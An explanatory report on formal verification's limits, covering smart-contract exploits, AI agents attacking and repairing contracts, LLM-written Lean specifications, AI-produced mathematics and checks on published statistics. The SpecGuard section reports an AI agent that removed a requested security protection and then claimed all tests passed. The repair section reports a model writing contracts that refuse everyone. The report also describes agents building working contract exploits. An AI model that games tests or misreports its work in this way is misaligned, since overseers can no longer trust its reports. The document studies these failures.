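Some losses start with a failure outside the contract's code. KelpDAO ran a bridge, which lets people move tokens between blockchains. Its contract on Ethereum released tokens when it received a signed message from another chain. In April 2026, an attacker compromised the one outside service whose signature the contract required, and took $292 million. Runtime Verification's *KelpDAO Audit Passed. $292M Left Anyway* (2026) says the contract did exactly what its designers intended.

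A verifier could have proved that the bridge never releases tokens without a valid signature, but users needed a guarantee that it never releases them without a genuine transfer on the other chain. The first guarantee implies the second only if the signer is honest and secure, which is an assumption about a company's computers and staff. Requiring several independent signatures would weaken the assumption but not remove it. Earlier the same month, another project, Drift Protocol, lost $285 million after attackers spent weeks deceiving the people who held its signing keys.

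Runtime Verification, which sells formal modelling, argues that modelling the whole system would have forced the team to list the signer as something that could fail. That seems right, since the dangerous setting was a single number that the code audit didn't cover. But someone still has to think of including the signer in the model.

### How many exploited bugs tools could find

Zhang and colleagues studied bugs from 2021 and 2022 to find out what share of them automatic tools could detect. They examined 37 published tools and counted a bug as detectable if at least one tool looked for that type of bug, assuming the tools never make mistakes. Even so, the tools could not detect 271 of 341 serious bugs from audit contests or 35 of 44 from deployed contracts, which is 79.5% of each group.

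Developers often run such tools before anyone else sees the code, so bugs that the tools can find are less likely to end up in the sample. The 80% is a share of the bugs that remained, and it would rise if the tools got better at removing the other 20%.

"Undetectable" also meant that no tool had the right rule, even if someone could write one. In one example, Bob could spend up to 10 of Alice's tokens. Because of one wrong word in the code, a third person could give herself the same allowance by transferring zero tokens. The rule that a transfer never increases anyone's allowance fits on one line, but a general tool cannot determine that this project needs it. Zhang and colleagues judged that about 40% of the undetectable bugs were specific to one project in this way, and thought that researchers could devise general tests for the rest.

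Writing rules specific to a project doesn't guarantee that errors will be caught either. Zhang and colleagues cite Compound, a large lender that lost over $80 million to an error in calculating interest, even though its code had been through nine audits and formal verification.

Huang and colleagues provide a newer count, by cause rather than by whether tools could have found the bug:

| Cause | Share of 541 exploits, 2020–2026 |
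|---|---|
| Accounting errors, including rounding | 32% |
| Price manipulation | 23% |
| Missing or weak access control | 18% |
| Unchecked inputs | 17% |
| Calling back before a balance changes, as in the DAO | 9% |

Nearly all these exploits took a single transaction, so the count largely leaves out captured votes, stolen keys and slower attacks. It therefore shows which coding mistakes are common, but not how much of the total risk comes from code.

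### AI agents as attackers and repairers

Smart contracts suit AI agents that look for vulnerabilities because anyone can check a proposed attack by running it on a copy of the blockchain. If the attack makes a profit, the contract is vulnerable, and nobody has to trust the agent that found it. Failing to find an attack does not prove that the contract is safe.

In a project with Anthropic published in December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues tested ten AI models on 405 contracts that attackers had already exploited. Together the models produced working attacks on 207 of them, worth $550 million in simulated funds. Some models may have read about these thefts during training, but the three best models together still succeeded on 56% of the contracts exploited after the models' training data ended. Two models also searched 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws and found two new flaws,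 worth $3,694. One model's search cost $3,476.

*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) reported a very different result. On 22 incidents from after the models' release, the best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of 110 attempts produced a working attack. The tests weren't equally hard. Xiao and colleagues gave agents the code and account balances at the start and allowed up to eight attempts, while Peng and colleagues gave no hints and made agents collect the data themselves. Newer models have since overtaken those used in both studies, so the lack of working attacks is weak evidence of what agents can do now.

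Repair is harder to check than attack, because a good repair has to stop every theft and still let customers use the contract. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the best setups exploited about 44% of contracts but repaired only about a quarter. One model's repairs blocked the original attack 98.9% of the time, but only 1.1% also let ordinary transactions through. The model had mostly written contracts that refused everyone, which satisfies a specification that only forbids theft. The repairs that passed were tested only by replaying past transactions, which is much weaker evidence than a proof.

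### What economists call incomplete contracts

In the 1980s and 1990s, the economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed a theory of contracts that can't cover everything. Some events can't be foreseen, and others are too expensive to describe in advance. Sometimes both sides know a fact, such as whether a supplier really tried, but can't prove it to a court. So it matters who has the right to decide when the contract has no answer. In the theory, the owner of the asset being used has that right. If a bakery rents an oven and later wants to run it hotter than anyone had discussed, the oven's owner decides.

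A smart contract is a program, so it always produces some result, even in a situation nobody foresaw, and the money may be gone before people notice. When a written contract has no clause for some event, people can negotiate or go to court.

People still decided some of these cases afterwards. Most of Ethereum's users reversed the DAO theft, and a court ruled on Mango Markets. Developers can also keep the power to change a contract, but only 153 of the 541 exploited contracts in Huang and colleagues' collection were designed to allow this. Whoever holds the keys to make such changes also becomes a target, as the signers at Drift did.

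Better AI could shrink some of these gaps by anticipating more situations and writing rules for them with little effort, and the facts on a blockchain are often public. But it can't make events outside the blockchain visible to a contract, and it can't decide for investors whether a hostile buyer of votes should be able to take their money.

### Whether each loss teaches a rule

Supporters of verification can reply that every one of these thefts produced a rule. Programmers now know to reduce balances before sending money, to average prices and to ignore newly acquired votes. Certora says it routinely proves rounding rules for other projects. On this view, specifications improve after thefts as building codes do after fires.

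The record supports this only in part. Ten years after the DAO theft, the same basic mistake still accounts for 9% of the exploits in Huang and colleagues' collection. Rounding was also a known danger before November 2025. According to Trail of Bits, attackers used a rounding flaw to drain Hundred Finance in 2023, and the same flaw led to one of the largest thefts of 2024, at Sonne Finance. Certora itself warned in April 2025 that rounding errors had already cost over $100 million. Balancer's older contracts stayed in use even though they had contained a flaw since 2021. A new rule helps only if someone applies it to old code, and many old contracts can't be changed.

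We also can't tell from lists of thefts how many attacks verification prevented. Projects choose whether to use it, and those that pay for it tend to hold more money and so attract better attackers.

A good rule can even exclude attacks that nobody has thought of. In *The Holy Grail*, Certora argues that its proof of a key property of Euler V2, a lending system, does this, and notes that specifications can be simpler than the exploits they prevent. For example, one of the rules Balancer lacked, "no operation reduces the value of a share", takes one line, while the attack took many carefully chosen trades.

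Such rules work best when a contract can measure value in its own tokens. A pool can compare the tokens behind each share before and after a trade without using their market price. A lending contract has to check whether selling a borrower's collateral would cover the loan, so it relies on a price from outside.

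## Experiments on turning requirements into formal specifications

Somebody has to think of rules like the ones Balancer lacked and write them in logic. If AI systems could turn ordinary requests into formal specifications, such rules would take much less work to produce. Researchers have tested whether they can mainly on software tasks, where the AI system's specification can be compared with existing tests, a known fix or a specification written by people.

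### Requests that contradict their own tests

SWE-bench is a collection of tasks based on real problems that people reported in open-source software. Each task has a plain-English description and a set of tests. In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) took 349 of these tasks and altered the tests so that no program could both do what the description asked and pass. AI agents often cheat on such tasks. One removed a security protection that the description had asked it to preserve, then reported that all tests passed.

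SpecGuard tries to prove the contradiction before any agent starts work. It uses a language model in three roles:

- a specification writer reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes a specification in Lean;
- a test translator turns the tests into Lean without judging them;
- a certifier writes a connector, which feeds each test's inputs to the specification and compares the results.

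For example, one task requires the Django web framework to print years with four digits, so the year 1 should appear as 0001. The altered test requires 001. SpecGuard's specification adds zeros until the number has four digits. The connector applies it to the year 1, gets 0001, and finds that this differs from the test's 001. Lean checks the calculation, and the result is a certificate that any program following the specification fails the test.

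The specification writer can't see the tests because it might copy an error from them into the specification. If the certifier can't find a legitimate way to connect a test to the specification, SpecGuard returns "inconclusive".

### What a specification has to represent

Biyani and Dvijotham sorted the tasks by what a faithful specification would have to represent. These are the average results over three runs with the model GPT-5.6 Sol:

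| What the specification has to represent | Tasks | Conflict proved | Inconclusive | Wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A sequence of steps that change the program's state | 18 | 68.5% | 22.2% | 5.6% |
| Only the inputs given to the function | 81 | 63.4% | 27.6% | 0.8% |
| The behaviour of the surrounding software framework | 202 | 51.0% | 35.3% | 8.6% |
| Something outside the available model of the program | 5 | 40.0% | 33.3% | 26.7% |
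| Fixtures, the data that a test loads before it starts | 28 | 25.0% | 41.7% | 27.4% |
| A long or complicated algorithm | 15 | 17.8% | 68.9% | 2.2% |

In the remaining runs, SpecGuard found the conflict by running the specification but didn't produce a Lean proof.

Complicated algorithms mostly led to inconclusive results rather than mistakes, so the obstacle there seems to be the amount of work. SpecGuard can write long specifications. Its 192-line specification for reading the dates that web servers send agreed with six of seven test cases, all but the one that had been altered to expect a time one second too late.

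Fixtures are more dangerous because the specification has to reconstruct data stored elsewhere, such as sample records in a database, and a mistake can produce a definite but wrong verdict. The 27.4% rate of wrong verdicts comes from only 28 tasks (about 23 of 84 runs), so the true rate could be quite different.

In 51 of the 349 tasks, the description never specified the behaviour that the altered test checked. For example, one request was about stacking empty matrices, but the altered test was about multiplying matrices, and SpecGuard correctly returned "inconclusive". Yet it "proved" a conflict in 32% of runs on these 51 tasks. The requirements used in those proofs must have come from somewhere other than the description, perhaps the existing code or the model's general knowledge, so these certificates deserve extra suspicion.

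### Where SpecGuard went wrong

Across six runs with four models, SpecGuard correctly detected the conflict in 1,301 of 2,094 attempts, or 62%. Most of the rest were inconclusive, but 153 ended in a wrong verdict. Biyani and Dvijotham audited 99 of these and traced 69% to the connector, 20% to a wrong or overly narrow specification, 8% to the translation of the tests, and none to Lean's proof checking.

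The main difficulty was therefore getting two separately written formal descriptions to refer to the same thing. When Biyani and Dvijotham also supplied the original tests, which showed the models what had changed, detection rose by 17 to 25 percentage points.

A valid proof can fail to establish the intended claim. An expert reviewed 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. In one case, the altered test required the program to report an error when it saved a figure. The specification had no way to represent an error, so the connector marked the test as failed without checking what it required. The verdict happened to be right, but Lean would have accepted the same proof whatever the test required.

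Asking a model for its opinion finds about as many conflicts as SpecGuard does. A majority vote over five attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol found 60% of them, and SpecGuard found 57%. But the vote cleared the other 40% as sound, while SpecGuard wrongly cleared only 8% and returned "inconclusive" on 35%. Holding back the inconclusive tasks too would stop about 92% of the conflicted tasks, but also about 24% of the unaltered ones.

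Biyani and Dvijotham also collected 22 real cases from 2026 in which a project's tests contradicted what its developers wanted. SpecGuard found nine of the contradictions, eight with a Lean certificate. It missed one and was inconclusive on the other twelve.

### Small functions with a reference specification

Models do much better on small, self-contained functions. *VERINA* (Ye, Yan and colleagues, 2025) contains 189 such tasks in Lean. One is to write a function that removes the item at a given position from a list. The reference specification requires that the position exist, that the result be one item shorter, that earlier items stay the same and that later items move up one place. Without the last requirement, a function could meet the specification and still return 1, 2, 4, 4 when removing the third item from 1, 2, 3, 4, 5.

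A specification can be too loose, like that one, or too strict. *Verus-SpecGym* (2026) calls a specification sound if it accepts no wrong results and complete if it accepts every right one. In 2025 the best model Ye and colleagues tested, OpenAI's o3, met both conditions on 52.3% of tasks. SpecGuard's specification writer has since produced specifications for 187 of the tasks, and Lean proved 180 of them (96.3%) equivalent to the human-written ones. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Ye and colleagues gave o3 a single attempt and graded its specifications partly with tests.

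Grading by tests can make a model look better or worse than it is. *VeriScale* (2026) added harder tests to VERINA and found that a model's specification score fell by about 24% in relative terms and its code score by about 11%. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 469 recorded failures on VERINA and found that the grading software itself had reported errors in 76% of them.

*CLEVER* (2025) grades specifications by proof instead of by tests. For each of its 161 programming problems, a model has to write a specification and prove it equivalent to a hidden one written by people. In the original evaluation, no method succeeded on more than three problems. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) tested newer AI agents on the benchmark in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, and the best succeeded on 67.

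They then investigated the failures and found that 80 of the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. A common mistake was to write "and" instead of "if … then". For example, "if the list isn't empty, the result is its largest number" might become "the list isn't empty and the result is its largest number", which no program can satisfy when the list is empty. By the agents' own assessment, up to 98.8% of the AI-written specifications were valid readings of the problem. Sosso and colleagues inspected this assessment for the best agent. On these tasks, the human experts were probably less reliable than the AI.

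Another 13 problems had more than one defensible reading. The English often didn't specify how to handle unusual inputs, so a model could write a good specification that differed from the reference. Sosso and colleagues asked one agent to list every reasonable reading of the problems it hadn't yet matched. It wrote 290 candidates, and only 15 matched the reference.

### Specifications that cover only part of a request

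Fixing a real program usually means changing several functions that depend on many others. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to write formal specifications for 500 SWE-bench tasks. The agents could see the correct fix and the hidden tests. Ma and colleagues then gave the tasks to Claude Opus 4.8, which could see neither.

The model solved 85% of the tasks unaided and about 95% when given the correct specification. Asking it to write its own specification first made no real difference. Three AI auditors attacked specifications that the model had written from the request alone, for example by looking for a wrong program that would satisfy them. On average across three verification systems, only 56% passed. The most common fault, in 42.5% of cases, was covering too few functions. A specification might describe one function perfectly but place no constraints on another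 that the request also affected.

The model lacked a full list of what each request required, but the formal languages could express nearly all the tasks. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 larger tasks, again using the known fixes, it produced specifications that passed every check in all three systems for 242 of them. Another 22 failed in every system, mostly because the fix only renamed or moved code, which changed nothing the specification could detect.

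The tests also had gaps. When AI auditors searched for inputs on which Claude's unaided fixes behaved differently from the known fix, the share of those fixes counted as correct fell from 85% to 58%. The auditors' judgments are weaker evidence than a proof, but anyone can rerun each difference they found as a test.

### Plans and systems with many parts

Results for plans are worse, though the evidence is limited. The Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL) describes a planning problem by its starting situation, its goal and the actions available. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8% to 34.2% of language models' translations into PDDL had the right meaning. The review rates the certainty of most of the field's main findings as very low, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow areas.

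*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could write specifications of systems in which many processes run at once, such as a network of servers. Models had to write 100 specifications in a language called TLA+ from English descriptions, and a program called a model checker explored every state that each specification allowed. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, wrote valid TLA+ 87% of the time but a correct specification only 16% of the time. Many of the failures occurred because the specification used different names from those the checker expected, and supplying the names raised the score to 26%.

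Passing the checker didn't always mean that a specification was useful, either. The three strongest models together passed on 10% of attempts, but only 1.7% of their attempts passed with a safety property shown to rule something out. The pass rate was 25% on basic specifications but only 2% on harder ones. All these models date from 2025, so current ones may do considerably better.

A small comparison of people and AI suggests another reason why plans are harder. *Specification Engineering* (Chechik, Kang and colleagues), the report of a September 2025 computer science seminar at Dagstuhl, Germany, includes preliminary results from Mauricio Castillo-Effen of Lockheed. He gave people and AI agents the same task of designing adaptable search-and-rescue drones. The agents produced well-formed documents, but they committed to details too early and lost track of the context. People kept reformulating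 the problem until they had settled what it meant, and only then formalized it.

### Translating the specification back into English

Someone who asks for a program often can't read Lean, so they can't tell whether a specification matches their request. *claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) has one model translate the specification back into English without seeing the request, then has a different model compare the translation with the request. In one example, the request was to remove the front element of a list, but the translation showed that the specification described removing the last.

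Amster and colleagues tested the method on 3,234 pairs of requests and specifications, drawn from small programs and competition mathematics. Some pairs contained planted errors, and others had a specification that looked different but meant the same thing. The average of the method's success rates on matching and mismatched pairs was 88% to 93%, depending on the formal language. For a single model that saw both texts at once, it was 80% to 84%. Amster and colleagues think the single model did worse because reading a request such as "sort a list" makes a model more likely to read sorting into the specification.

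That still leaves roughly one error in ten undetected, and a verifier wouldn't catch those errors either. In the part of the test that used Dafny, a language for verified programs, all 182 mismatched pairs had passed verification. Most of the planted errors were small edits, so the detection rate may differ for mistakes that models make by themselves.

### Compilers and web browsers

In each of these experiments, the researchers needed something to compare the specification with, so the results show how well AI can formalize small software tasks that people already knew how to check. They can't give a success rate for policy or strategy. The dispute over the Royal Free maternity ward, for example, had no known fix and no set of tests that both sides accepted.

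Galois, a company that does formal verification for clients, argues in its essay *Specifications Don't Exist* that much ordinary software also lacks a natural specification. For example, nobody can state formally what a web browser is supposed to do. A compiler does have a natural specification. It translates a program into instructions a computer can run, and the compiled program should behave as the original did. Researchers have already verified one compiler, so verifying another would be expensive rather than difficult.

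Galois thinks that the most useful specifications use fairly simple mathematics and make the system easier to understand. These specifications describe systems that have a clear boundary, and designers and users agree on what should happen at that boundary. The specification also stays much the same as the system develops. Compilers, cryptographic libraries and small operating-system cores fit this description, but most systems don't. When Galois told clients that a system broke its written requirements, the clients often replied that it didn't matter or that they had changed the requirement months ago.

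After several years of work, Galois's formal specification of the PDF format described neither how real PDF readers behave nor how Galois thought they should. The format was hard to specify despite its well-maintained standard and the many programs that read it. People blame the reader when a file won't open, so every reader tries to repair faulty files, and each does it slightly differently. Galois couldn't classify most files in a large collection of PDFs as clearly good or clearly bad.

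This shows only that PDF has no agreed specification today, and a stricter format may still be possible. Engineers could also start new systems from a formal specification, though Galois doubts that the benefits would usually justify the cost. Even for a browser, engineers can specify some limited properties. For example, the programming language Rust can guarantee that a program written in its safe part makes no memory errors, whatever else the program does.

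Galois predicts that if AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will quickly verify every compiler and then get stuck, because "Even Claude can't tell us what to want". Ma and colleagues' results partly support this, since Claude gained nothing from writing its own specifications. But the developers in that experiment knew what they wanted, and Claude failed to infer it from their request. Better models could infer this correctly, but they couldn't settle what a browser should do where its users disagree.

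### What the Dagstuhl seminar left unsolved

The specialists at Dagstuhl disagreed about what a specification is. Some meant a description of how a program should behave, while others would have included almost anything developers produce, even the code. They decided instead to discuss what properties a specification should have, but Chechik and colleagues report that the field also has no shared definition of a good one.

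Several practical problems remain open:

- how to confirm that a specification matches the world and what people want;
- how to combine proofs about separate parts into an argument about the whole system;
- how to keep specifications and proofs up to date when requirements change;
- how to make specifications readable for the people who depend on them.

The participants disagreed about how far to rely on language models. One working group wanted models to generate and explain specifications but not to judge them. Another listed models as judges among the promising approaches for tasks with no conventional test. *SWE-Proof* and *claimcheck* have since used models as judges. Participants also warned that when one model writes both the code and the specification, the two may share a bias. SpecGuard has a version of this problem because each run uses one model in all three roles, although hiding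 the tests from the specification writer should help.

A third group thought that experts in a field such as medicine or aviation could use a language model to find cases they had overlooked when describing the field formally. It advised against encouraging non-experts to write these descriptions with a model's help, because non-experts couldn't tell whether the model's answers were right.

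## Which parts of scientific research can be formally checked

A study of a new painkiller might derive a formula for the dose, report average pain scores from a trial and conclude that the drug works. A proof assistant can check the derivation, and simple arithmetic can expose some mistakes in the averages. But only patients' responses can show whether the drug works. Scientists also have no agreed test for deciding whether a drug is worth years of study.

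### 722 mathematics papers in one day

Mathematics is the easiest kind of research to check, because a proof assistant can verify the whole argument. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, on 372 problems in geometry, algebra, computer science and other subjects. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the manuscripts fully solved 63% of these problems and special cases of another 27%. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. Human referees often take months to check one paper.

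The next day OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts. As Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them, and the other two relied on a construction from it. By 10 October, another 14 had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in advanced mathematics. These numbers include only the errors found in the first few days.

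About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean. None of the three withdrawn papers did. Lean would have rejected a proof that depended on the wrong sign.

### What Lean checks and what a reader must confirm

A Lean file contains a statement and a proof, and Lean checks that the proof establishes that exact statement. Xena gives an example of a statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

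for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still accepts the file, because a theorem can be stated without a proof. Lean would reject any attempted proof, so people would soon notice the mistake.

A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. If a typo required n to be both at least 3 and less than 3, no n would qualify, and Lean would accept a one-line proof. A reader therefore has to confirm that the statement and its definitions mean the same thing as in the paper. Software can check the rest, including that the proof has no gaps and adds no new assumptions.

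For some theorems, even the statement takes a long time to read. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The AI company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it, and defining the terms in the statement alone takes about 5,600 lines of code. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the "sporadic" groups, the exceptions that fit no general pattern. The best evidence that the definitions are correct is that the proof succeeded, because a wrongly defined group would probably have made the list incomplete and the theorem false.

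A Lean file can also prove less than the paper it accompanies. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with Lean code, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed otherwise, and it said it would add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

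### Bugs in the checker

Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, can also be wrong. In July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. The conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it's even, or triple it and add one when it's odd. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, by Lean's creator (de Moura, 2026), explains that the file exploited a missing check in the kernel. The file also exploited an unrelated bug to pass an independent checker that was a week out of date. The Lean team released a kernel fix within an hour of receiving a report that isolated the problem.

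Since October, Lean has come with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, has a proof that it can't accept a contradiction if ordinary set theory is consistent. According to de Moura's *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026), Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under close human supervision. A bug in the software that compiles or runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the team made a second version in another programming language. For a false proof to pass both, the same mistake would probably have to occur in two unrelated compilers.

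When an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in Lean in November 2026, mathematicians used con-leche to check it. Breitner, who supervised the work on con-leche, has not seen an AI agent exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to (*Riemann con leche*, 2026). A misread statement is now a more likely problem than a faulty kernel, at least for people who use several up-to-date checkers.

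Formalizing older papers has mostly uncovered smaller problems. *EconCSLib* (2026), a project covering research that combines economics and computer science, reports minor errors, unstated assumptions and some true theorems with incorrect proofs. An AI agent found new proofs for those theorems. The project had not yet found a fatal mistake in any paper.

### An error in a physics paper

*The Future of AI-assisted Physics* (Krippendorf, Sarra and Tooby-Smith, 2026) distinguishes three questions about a formalized physics derivation: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether the statement expresses the intended physical argument, and whether the assumptions suit the system being studied. Lean can check only the first. The third is an additional question that a mathematician formalizing a proof does not have to ask.

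Formalizing known results can be valuable because it can expose errors. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to formalize a standard result for a physics library and found that it was false. The result came from a widely cited 2006 paper and concerned the stability of a theory with two Higgs fields instead of one. Such a theory is stable only if its energy can't fall without limit.

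The 2006 paper tested this one direction at a time, where a direction is roughly a fixed mixture of the two fields. If K is the size of the fields, the energy in a given direction is:

J₂K + J₄K²

J₂ and J₄ are numbers that depend on the direction. The paper claimed that the theory is stable exactly when, in every direction, either J₄ is positive, or J₄ is zero and J₂ is not negative. Under this condition, the energy in each direction does have a lowest value, which is −J₂²/4J₄ when J₂ is negative.

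But there are infinitely many directions, so their lowest values may have no lower limit. In Tooby-Smith's counterexample, we can label some of the directions by an angle. The lowest energy is −0.25 at 90 degrees, about −33 at 10 degrees and about −3,283 at 1 degree. At 0 degrees the energy is always zero. Every direction therefore passes the test, even though the energy has no lower limit.

Tooby-Smith believes this is the first non-trivial error found in a physics paper through formalization. It affects only theories on the boundary between stable and unstable, so he doesn't expect it to have much effect on later work. He chose the paper because he thought it was easy to formalize and unlikely to contain a mistake. He worries that many other papers would fail the same scrutiny. The case shows that a false theorem can remain a standard reference for 20 years, though a single case isn't enough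 to tell how common such errors are.

### Valid proofs with no physics in them

A textbook might ask students to show that an object starting from rest, with constant acceleration a, travels a distance of at²/2 in time t. *AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) describes a useless formal version, which defines "distance travelled" as at²/2 and then proves that it equals at²/2. Lean accepts this proof. A faithful version would describe a position that changes with time, starts at zero with zero speed and has constant acceleration a, and would then derive the formula, as the exercise asks.

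Other mistakes are harder to notice. Yin and colleagues found one in an existing set of test problems about quantum algorithms. The problem was to show that an error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as K/m, for some fixed number K, as the number of steps m grows. The formal version let K depend on m, so even an error of m², which grows with m, would pass, because we could choose K = m³.

One safeguard against wrong definitions is to prove many known results from them. Yin and colleagues formalized 479 items from a textbook on quantum computing. The median item shared 84% of the formal definitions and results it depended on with at least one other item. A wrong definition would probably have made some known result impossible to prove. This safeguard works less well for a new theory, which has few known results to test it against.

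The same limits apply in chemistry. *Formalizing Chemical Physics using the Lean Theorem Prover* (2022) checks the derivation of the BET equation, which chemists use to estimate a material's surface area from how much gas sticks to it. The underlying theory, from 1938, assumes that gas molecules can pile up in an unlimited number of layers. Lean can confirm that the equation follows from the theory's assumptions. But the equation predicts that the amount of gas grows without limit as the pressure approaches saturation, which is impossible in a real sample. Chemists therefore apply it only over a limited range of pressures, which they chose by comparing it with experiments.

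### Verified calculations

Much of science depends on computer programs, and a proof can show that a program carries out the intended calculation. Krippendorf and colleagues cite a Lean program that calculates surface areas from the BET equation and a formal proof about the Monte Carlo method, which estimates an average by taking random samples.

A guarantee for a random method has to be stated in terms of probability. Suppose n independent samples each lie between 0 and 1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that their average differs from the true mean by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). With 50,000 samples, the chance of an error above 0.01 is less than one in 10,000. The guarantee fails if the samples aren't independent.

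Scientists also use neural networks to approximate the solutions of equations that describe change over time. A tool called ∂-CROWN can prove how closely a network satisfies such an equation at every point in a region, not just at tested points. But a network can nearly satisfy an equation and still be far from its solution. Suppose a quantity starts at zero and always grows at a rate equal to its own size, so it stays at zero. The function 0.001(eᵗ − 1) also starts at zero and misses the growth rule by only 0.001 at every moment, but it reaches about 22 by time 10. To bound the error in the solution, researchers also need to know how much the equation magnifies small errors.

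### Checking published statistics with GRIM and statcheck

A few checks need only the numbers printed in a paper. *The GRIM Test* (Brown and Heathers, 2017) introduced a way to check whether a reported mean is possible. Suppose 28 people each answer a question with a whole number from 1 to 7, and the paper reports a mean of 5.19. The total of their answers must be a whole number, but 145/28 rounds to 5.18 and 146/28 rounds to 5.21. No total gives 5.19, so the paper contains a mistake.

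With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible two-digit decimal endings can occur, so GRIM would catch about 72% of random errors in the decimals. With 100 people or more, every ending is possible and the test catches nothing. It also catches nothing if each of the 28 people answers four questions and the paper averages all 112 answers.

Brown and Heathers examined 260 psychology articles and could test 71 of them. About half of those 71 contained at least one impossible mean. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine sets, all of which confirmed an error. Many such errors are innocent. For example, one of 28 participants may have skipped the question, so the mean was calculated from 27 answers.

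Statcheck is a program that looks for contradictions in reported significance tests. Psychologists usually report a test statistic, the degrees of freedom (which depend on the sample size) and a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect. The first two determine the third, so a computer can recalculate it. If a paper reports t(28) = 2.00 and p = .04, statcheck calculates a p-value of about .055, which is above the usual .05 threshold for significance.

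In *The Prevalence of Statistical Reporting Errors in Psychology (1985–2013)* (2016), Nuijten and colleagues used statcheck to check more than 250,000 p-values from eight psychology journals. Half of the articles that reported these p-values contained at least one inconsistency. In one article in eight, an inconsistency might have changed whether a result counted as significant. These figures include some false alarms, because statcheck can misread unusual tests.

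The specification for both checks requires only that the printed numbers agree with each other, so someone who invents 28 answers and averages them correctly will pass.

### Claims that need measurement

A proof derives a conclusion from premises, so any fact about the world has to enter as a premise. Lean could verify that if a drug blocks a certain enzyme and blocking that enzyme relieves pain, then the drug relieves pain. Only experiments can show whether the two premises are true.

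Repeating an experiment is the closest thing most sciences have to a checker, but it's slow and often gives a different answer. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration repeated 100 psychology studies and found significant results in only 36% of the replications, compared with 97% of the originals. The SCORE project tried to replicate findings from 164 papers in the social and behavioural sciences, and reported in 2026 that about half held up. A failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false, because replications with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect will miss one real effect in five.

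Papers sometimes don't specify exactly what experiment was done. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, planned to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. None of the papers described an experiment in enough detail for the team to design a replication without asking the original researchers. The team completed 50 experiments from 23 papers, and the median effect was 85% smaller than in the originals.

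Scientists may disagree about a result even when they have identical data. Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same records and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin (*Many Analysts, One Data Set*, 2018). Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine didn't. Each team could have proved its arithmetic correct, but they differed over what to adjust for, such as a player's position or league.

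Scientists can fix some of these choices by writing down the hypothesis and the analysis before they collect any data. A program could then check that they followed the plan. Editors at some journals accept a paper based on its plan, whatever the result. Scheel and colleagues compared 71 such papers in psychology with 152 ordinary ones in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the first hypothesis in 44% of the papers accepted in advance and in 96% of the ordinary ones. Such a large gap suggests that much of the ordinary literature leaves out failures, although scientists may also save riskier hypotheses for papers accepted in advance.

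AI can now find possible discoveries faster than laboratories can test them. In September 2026, Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists have adapted for gene editing. A program can confirm that the DNA sequences are in the database and calculate how closely they resemble known ones, but it can't prove what the enzymes do inside a cell. According to CNN, their function was still unknown in early October.

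The databases also couldn't show whether the finding was new. CNN quotes Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, saying it was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He didn't allege deliberate copying. Anthropic told The New York Times that it doesn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't see them.

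In some fields a formal proof could do harm by making a weak argument look certain. Krippendorf and colleagues give history as an example, because every event has many causes that are hard to model. Someone could formalize an argument about why the First World War began, but nearly all the disagreement would be about its premises.

### Which questions are worth asking

Leech and colleagues say that the AI model behind OpenAI's manuscripts was given about 4,000 major open problems, which mathematicians had already judged worth solving, rather than choosing its own. They also report that the apparent proofs cover 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but AI systems compiled that ranking. Lean can check a proof of any problem on the list, but it can't check whether the ranking is right.

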